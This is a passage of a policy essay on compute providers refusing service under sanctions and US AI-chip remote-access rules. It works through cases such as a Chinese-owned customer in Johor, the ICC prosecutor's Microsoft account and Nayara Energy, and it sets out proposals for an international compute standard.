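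Published figures would help reveal patterns, such as a provider suspending its competitors five times as often as companies it has invested in. But a provider may have only twenty customers of this size, and if it reports one refusal, the industry will soon guess which customer it refused. Figures on official pressure might be more useful. Providers could record every contact in which an official asks them to drop a customer, publish the totals for each agency, and give the customer the record of any contact about it unless a court orders secrecy. The customer would then have evidence of which official pressed which provider, and when, which the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked.

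An outside auditor could read the confidential files and check whether the provider had treated similar customers alike. The auditor should not depend on the provider for its fees, or it will have the same conflict of interest as the credit rating agencies. Audits come too late to help the refused customer, unless they lead to compensation.

When suspicion is the only ground for refusal, it is probably best for a public agency to decide. The provider would pass on what it knows and keep the customer on hold for a few days while the agency investigates. In an emergency, the provider could refuse first and ask the agency to confirm the decision afterwards. Providers with a stake in the customer or in a competing product would have to refer every case, including those they wanted to drop. An agency can be slow. A president can also put pressure on it as easily as on a company, so it would have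 to give reasons that a court could review.

The 1961 gambling law is a good model for liability rules because it protects telephone companies only when they act on an official notice. The PROTECT-IP bill of 2011, which Congress abandoned, would have protected companies much more broadly. Benkler objected that it would give payment and technical companies immunity for refusing service to websites suspected of copyright violations, even when no court would have ordered them to go that far. A company with that protection has little reason to hesitate before refusing a customer. Compute providers should therefore have immunity when they report a customer or obey the agency's decision, but customers should be able to sue them over refusals they decide on themselves.

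The applicant might well prefer to deal with an agency. A provider in Virginia can only ask for the holding company's share register, but an agency could demand bank records and question the investor under oath. If the investor turned out to be genuine, the agency could clear the order without telling the provider the investor's name.

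## Refusal across borders

Suppose the applicant's holding company turns out to belong to a firm in Shenzhen, and the applicant rents its 4,000 chips from a Singaporean reseller, which rents them from a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The US, Malaysia, Singapore and China each have some claim to regulate this deal, and their laws treat it differently.

### How one state's decision reaches a customer abroad

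A state can most easily give orders to its own companies. US sanctions bind "US persons", which include American citizens and any company organised under American law, along with its foreign branches. Foreign subsidiaries usually aren't covered, except under the Cuba and Iran programmes. But a cloud subsidiary depends on its parent's software and engineers, and the parent is not allowed to help it do what the parent couldn't legally do itself.

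A country has power over the data centres on its territory and everything in them. Its police can enter the building and its courts can freeze an account, whoever owns the company. EU sanctions work partly this way, since they apply to any company, whatever its nationality, for business it does wholly or partly in the EU.

US export controls cover Nvidia's chips even though most are made in Taiwan, because American technology goes into making them. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) points out that the new licence requirement for five countries also covers servers and components built outside the US with US technology. Whether a buyer needs a licence also depends on its parent company. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs one wherever it operates, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5*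 (2026).

A government can also forbid dealings with a named person or company. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, which restricts only goods, software and technology. Within days Malaysia went further and pledged to tell its data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve the blacklisted firms, as reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

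Contracts can reach customers whom no law covers. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and to cap Chinese business at 49% of the services they offer, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Nvidia presumably chose that figure because BIS's older test is whether a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it. If the operator in Johor promises Nvidia something about its customers, it has to get the same promise from the reseller, and the reseller has to get it from the applicant.

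### A Chinese-owned customer in Johor

Under US law, the Malaysian operator is the one that must refuse the order. The order is far over the remote access rule's threshold, so the operator needs a licence even though its only contract is with a Singaporean company. Moving the parent's headquarters to Hong Kong wouldn't remove this requirement, because the rule treats Hong Kong as part of China (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

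The reseller's position is less clear. According to WilmerHale, the licence requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, and a company that only sells computing time may not meet either condition. But US export law also penalises anyone who causes or helps someone else's violation, so a reseller that conceals the owner in Shenzhen takes a serious risk. If the reseller instead resold servers to Johor, it would need its own licence from BIS, according to The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*.

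Malaysian law doesn't require anyone to refuse customers. Malaysia has no licence requirement for importing AI chips and has not required data centres to disclose who their users are. Since July 2025 it has required a permit when American AI chips leave or pass through the country, but in this deal the chips stay where they are. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* describes the legal basis for the permit rule, a catch-all power in the Strategic Trade Act of 2010.

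Singapore doesn't enforce US export controls either, but it does act against companies that lie. Its police and customs investigated Megaspeed and others in 2025 over potential false declarations in the purchase of servers, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. So the reseller may commit an offence in Singapore if it falsely tells the operator that its customer is American-owned, even though serving that customer is lawful there.

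| Party | Whom it must refuse | Under which law |
|---|---|---|
| US server maker | The operator, if it wants more chips and has no BIS licence | US export rules |
| Malaysian operator | The reseller, for this customer's work, unless BIS grants a licence | US export rules only |
| Singaporean reseller | Probably nobody, but it may not lie about the customer | Singaporean law on false statements; US law on aiding violations |
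| Chinese-owned customer | Nobody, and it may be able to sue those who refuse it | Chinese law against foreign sanctions |

If the operator has already signed a contract, refusing service may put it in breach. English courts generally won't enforce a contract that is illegal in the country where it must be performed, and courts in Singapore and Malaysia take a similar approach. That rule doesn't excuse the operator here, because it performs the contract in Malaysia, where doing so is legal. The operator therefore needs a clause that lets it stop work when a US licence is missing.

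The company in Johor also has to find out who the customer is. The analyst Royce Tan pointed out in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Colocation operators, which provide the building and power for other companies' machines, may know very little about who uses them. The law makes the Johor company responsible for refusing the customer, even though the customer's name is on file in Singapore.

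### The International Criminal Court's prosecutor

In November 2024 the International Criminal Court in The Hague issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister. President Trump responded in February 2025 with an order that imposed sanctions on the court's British prosecutor, Karim Khan. The order forbids US persons to provide him with funds, goods or services. The order named Khan but not the court, which was a Microsoft customer.

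On 15 May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official from its services. It said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and its president, Brad Smith, repeated that denial in June.

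The two accounts agree that Khan lost a Microsoft service because of the sanctions and that the court as a whole kept its service. They do not establish whether Microsoft closed his account or the court removed him to protect everyone else's service, and Microsoft declined to explain. The difference is not very important, because the court is unlikely to have disconnected its own prosecutor unless it feared losing its contract.

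Proton is a Swiss company, not a US person, so the order's ban on services didn't bind it. But the order also lets the US sanction anyone, of any nationality, who materially assists a sanctioned person, and a company with American customers has to take that threat seriously. US sanctions can therefore affect providers in other countries without those countries' governments agreeing to them.

The US later put sanctions on several of the court's judges. One of them, Nicolas Guillou of France, told Le Monde that companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France.

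In October 2025 the court confirmed a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk. openDesk is a package of open-source programs from the Centre for Digital Sovereignty, a company owned by the German government. Microsoft said it saw nothing to stop it from serving the court in future. The court had about 1,800 workstations, so the loss to Microsoft was small, but other European public bodies were watching the switch.

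### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs a refinery in the Indian state of Gujarat with about 8% of the country's refining capacity. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara as part of a package against Russia's oil trade. Four days later its employees lost access to their Outlook email and to Teams, Microsoft's program for calls and messages.

Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. It complained that Microsoft had acted without notice and was denying it access to its own data and to software it had fully paid for. It argued that no American or Indian law required the suspension and that Microsoft had relied on its own reading of European sanctions. In the meantime, Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, eight days after suspending them, and said it was in talks with the EU about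 keeping them running. The case ended without a ruling.

The suspension and restoration are undisputed, but the legal reason for each is unclear because Microsoft never published one. The EU has authority over Microsoft's Irish subsidiary, which supplies many of Microsoft's customers outside the Americas, and over any part of the service that runs from Europe, but not over an Indian refinery or a company in Washington state as such. EU sanctions forbid companies from making "economic resources" available to a listed firm, and it is debatable whether a mailbox counts as one. Microsoft may have suspended service first and taken legal advice afterwards. It may also have restored service because of the lawsuit and the risk of alarming its other large customers in India.

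India's government said it did not recognise unilateral sanctions, but it had no quick way to make an American company restore a service. Nayara was in a worse position than Khan in one respect, because neither it nor India had any part in the decision in Brussels, while Khan's government is a US ally and belongs to the court. Losing compute could be more disruptive than losing email. Nayara could replace its email service in days, but a company that trains models on rented chips would need weeks to find and set up a new cluster.

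### When obeying one law breaks another

Some states forbid companies to obey other states' sanctions. The EU's blocking statute of 1996 prohibits EU companies from complying with the US laws listed in its annex, which concern Cuba and Iran. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if not complying would seriously damage it. Anyone who loses money because of a listed law can sue to recover it.

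In the leading case, Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, in 2018, soon after the US renewed its sanctions. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the US. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2021 that the blocking statute applies even without an order from a US official. A provider may normally end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it did so to comply with a listed US law, it has to prove otherwise. The court added that national judges must weigh the harm to the provider before they force it to continue the contract.

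A compute provider could be in the same position, but only if the EU lists the US law concerned in the statute's annex. Guillou has called on the EU to use the statute against the sanctions on the court, but the EU had not done so by the end of 2025. The annex doesn't cover US chip controls either, so the operator of a German data centre that turns away a Chinese developer because of the remote access rule does not break any European blocking law.

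A data centre may have trouble with European data-protection law when an American server maker asks for the names of the people who own its customers, because those names are personal data. A US regulation doesn't count as a "legal obligation" that justifies handing them over, so the data centre has to show a legitimate interest that outweighs the owners' privacy. Stricter limits apply when a foreign government demands data. An order from a foreign court or agency is not enough on its own to justify sending personal data abroad unless a treaty supports it, and the EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to guard against unlawful foreign government access to non-personal data they hold in the EU. Yet the US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to produce data they control wherever they store it. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told the French Senate under oath that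 he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without French consent, though he added that this had never happened.

China's rules go furthest. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids any organisation or individual to carry out or help carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens and companies, and lets the victims sue in Chinese courts. The Commerce Ministry invoked such rules after BIS warned companies worldwide in May 2025 that using certain Huawei AI chips might violate US export controls. The ministry said that anyone who implements or helps implement the US measures could break Chinese law, as reported in SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*.

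The operator in Johor probably faces less risk from China than from the United States. It can't expand without American chips, whereas a Chinese judgment would hurt it only if it had assets in China or wanted more Chinese customers. A server maker with factories and sales in China has more to fear from China. In February 2025 China put PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein, on its list of "unreliable entities" after accusing it of boycotting cotton from Xinjiang, which US law largely bars from import. A company with business in both countries may be unable to comply with both countries' laws, and will tend to obey the government that can do it more damage.

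### European clouds under European control

Two weeks before the story about Khan's email, Microsoft had promised European customers that it would fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. The promise offers customers some protection, but it covers an order to shut down a cloud more clearly than a sanction on one named person. Microsoft would probably lose a court challenge to such a sanction, and would have to obey it while the case was pending.

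In January 2026 AWS opened a separate "European Sovereign Cloud" in the German state of Brandenburg, with a planned investment of €7.8 billion. German companies with EU-resident staff run it, and AWS says they could keep it running if cut off from the rest of the company. This protects the service against a severed cable or an order to a manager in Seattle. But Amazon still owns it, and an American parent company is not allowed to help its subsidiary serve someone under US sanctions.

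Governments have started to move some of their own work to European suppliers. In October 2025 the European Commission launched a €180 million tender that scores cloud companies on criteria including which countries' laws could apply to them and where their components come from. In January 2026 France announced that by 2027 its civil servants would replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with Visio, a program the state had developed.

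These measures work much better for email, documents and storage than for AI. A French-owned cloud with French staff and a data centre in Lille still runs its AI jobs on Nvidia's chips, and the remote access rule applies to those chips in Lille as it does in Johor. European ownership may even be a disadvantage, because a European operator in São Paulo needs a US licence for its chips, while AWS is exempt because its parent is American. Europe could avoid these US rules only with chips that use no controlled American technology, and it doesn't make any competitive chips of that kind.

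### Reactions to the remote access rule

Malaysia has the most at stake in the region. Its industry estimates that about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity, or some 700 megawatts, serves the Chinese market. Much of that may run ordinary cloud services, but about one megawatt of H100s is enough to reach the rule's threshold. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, calculated that if operations stopped for six months, its worst case, economic growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower.

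The Malaysian government decided to cooperate. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Malaysian journalists that operators who want American chips have to follow American rules, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. He also wanted the US to check buyers itself and tell Malaysia which companies planned to bring in chips. His ministry had no details about operators' Chinese customers. It was introducing a requirement for data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of chips they import. The requirement would cover only chips subject to US export controls, so Malaysia is in effect adopting an American category in its own law.

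Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said "We do not enforce America's export controls", but offered "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* reports. BIS had already inspected Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025. Wong complained that Singapore had not received all the information it requested from the US for its own investigation. He was less worried about trade passing through Singapore, because the country accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 statistics but used only 1% of the chips.

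Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said that Indonesia was non-aligned and that its use of AI chips broke no international law, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026). Ten days later, her ministry asked data centres to follow the principles of "Know Your Customer" and "Know Your Customer's Workload", according to JawaPos' *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026). The workload principle goes beyond what the American rule requires and what most providers can find out.

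Thailand also promised to scrutinise importers of advanced chips and act against re-exports, but its vice minister for commerce warned that new projects might not be completed without American approval. By then, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026), which cites a Financial Times report, Nvidia was holding back servers from all four South-East Asian countries while it worked out how to comply. Singapore's government noted that such reports were unconfirmed. If they are right, a rule aimed at large Chinese customers also temporarily stopped shipments to everyone else in those countries.

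In Brazil, an association of about 2,000 software and technology companies objected that the rule favours American subsidiaries over Brazilian firms. The government set up a task force and did not rule out contesting the measure. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reports that officials were nonetheless fairly calm and recognised that control over the chip supply gives the US great influence. In *Entre Washington e Pequim*, Antonelli (2026) accepts the American security argument but objects that Brazil's decisions about its own infrastructure now depend on a foreign power's permission.

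China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists". Its Foreign Ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* in the state newspaper Global Times. The complaint has some force, since the rule governs what a Malaysian company may sell to a Chinese one in Malaysia. But China also asserts legal authority over what companies abroad do when they comply with American measures. In 2025 it issued export controls on rare earths that covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material, then suspended them under a trade truce.

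All five countries on the American list had reason to doubt that security was the only motive. On the Friday after the rule came out, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026).

### What an international standard would need

The US has in effect begun to grade other countries. When BIS considers a licence for Brazil, it looks at how well Brazil's own export controls work and how much its officials cooperate, according to Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, wider chip controls and a lower standing in the American system. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. This puts pressure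 on countries as the grey list of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does, but the US alone decides and nobody reviews its decisions.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more collective version, in which an international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, instead of companies, on how well they regulate AI. Participating states would agree not to import goods produced with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export AI chips to those jurisdictions. A country that hosts badly supervised data centres could then lose both chip supplies and export markets.

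Peer review might work well for compute, because reviewers can check the results physically. They could compare a country's chip imports with the chips its data centres report, and the electricity bills with both. Malaysia's planned disclosures would supply most of these numbers. Reviewers could also place test orders. In a study of shell companies published in full in 2014, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens. A reviewer who asks ten providers for 1,000 chips through a company with a hidden owner would learn more than one who reads the providers' procedures.

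The same study suggests that powerful countries would have trouble passing an honest review. The US would fail the most basic test of the standard it wants other countries to meet, because its data centres have no general duty to identify their customers.

A standard-setting body could publish a common list of red flags, drawing on what providers know about odd usage patterns and what the states that host data centres know about their own company registers. The list could include an owner who can't be identified, payments from unrelated companies, or a reseller that won't name the final user. Most governments could accept signs like these, because hackers and fraudsters threaten them all.

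Governments would not agree to treat a Chinese parent company as a red flag. Money laundering is a crime almost everywhere, and China belongs to the FATF, which sets the international standards against it. But a Chinese company that trains a language model in Johor commits no crime in Malaysia, Singapore or China. The American rule is meant to limit China's access to computing, and China would have to be part of any global standard. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls, faces a similar difficulty on a smaller scale because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member.

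A workable standard would therefore probably leave nationality out and cover identity, ownership, record-keeping and very large training runs. Each state could still add its own prohibitions. Such a standard has some basis in international law, under which states must take reasonable care that others don't use their territory to harm foreign states. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes that states meet this duty by regulating compute providers, with stricter rules where the potential harm is graver and the provider has more knowledge and control. It does not claim that providers have a general duty under international law.

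Weaker states would gain most from having any rules. Malaysia could learn in advance how to avoid being listed and how to get off the list. A standard could require the US to share what it knows about suspect companies, which Singapore and Malaysia have both had to ask for. A government such as Singapore's might also find inspectors from several countries easier to defend at home than American officials inspecting its data centres.

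They would also lose something. A government with few trained inspectors would have to assign them to data centres, perhaps to guard against threats it considers remote. The FATF has about forty members, and the other countries that follow its standards had little say in writing them. If the main buyers and makers of chips wrote a compute standard the same way, Indonesia would give up some of its non-alignment and much of its Chinese business in return for access that it had without needing permission until November.

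### Should one state act first?

The case for the US acting alone is that international agreement takes years and the US has leverage now. Other countries have followed its moves in the past. In October 2022 the US restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China by itself, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls the next year. In 2010 Congress threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the US unless they reported their American customers. Governments disliked this, but by 2014 the OECD had turned the idea into a common standard for exchanging information on bank accounts, which more than a hundred jurisdictions now apply. The US has never joined the standard, which shows that a country that acts first can end up exempting itself from the rules others adopt.

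The early reactions to the remote access rule fit this argument. Within two weeks, Malaysia and Indonesia were asking data centres new questions and Singapore had offered to help with checks, which a conference would be unlikely to have achieved by December.

Opponents argue that states and customers will look for suppliers who don't impose American conditions. Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the US, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). In July 2025, when a narrower US rule was still only a draft, the head of a Thai technology company said that Thailand might have to turn to Chinese technology if it lost access to Western chips, according to Bangkok Post's *Jitters over ban on AI chip exports*. The day after the November rule came out, shares in China's largest contract chipmaker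 rose by as much as 9%.

This happened with commercial satellites after the US put them under its arms export rules in 1999. European manufacturers developed models without American parts and advertised them as free of those rules. By the time Congress loosened the controls in 2013, American companies had lost customers they did not easily win back.

How quickly it could happen with AI chips depends on China's factories. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). A country expected to rent that much computing doesn't yet have many chips to export. Malaysia and Thailand have no real alternative to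 American hardware for the next year or two, so the rule will probably hold until then. After that, it will hold only where governments want the checks for their own reasons.

Acting first is defensible if the US uses the time to make the rules acceptable to other countries. It could publish what Malaysia or Brazil must do to come off the list of five, and let a body other than BIS judge whether they have done it. It would also have to check the customers of data centres in the US, which the rule does not cover.
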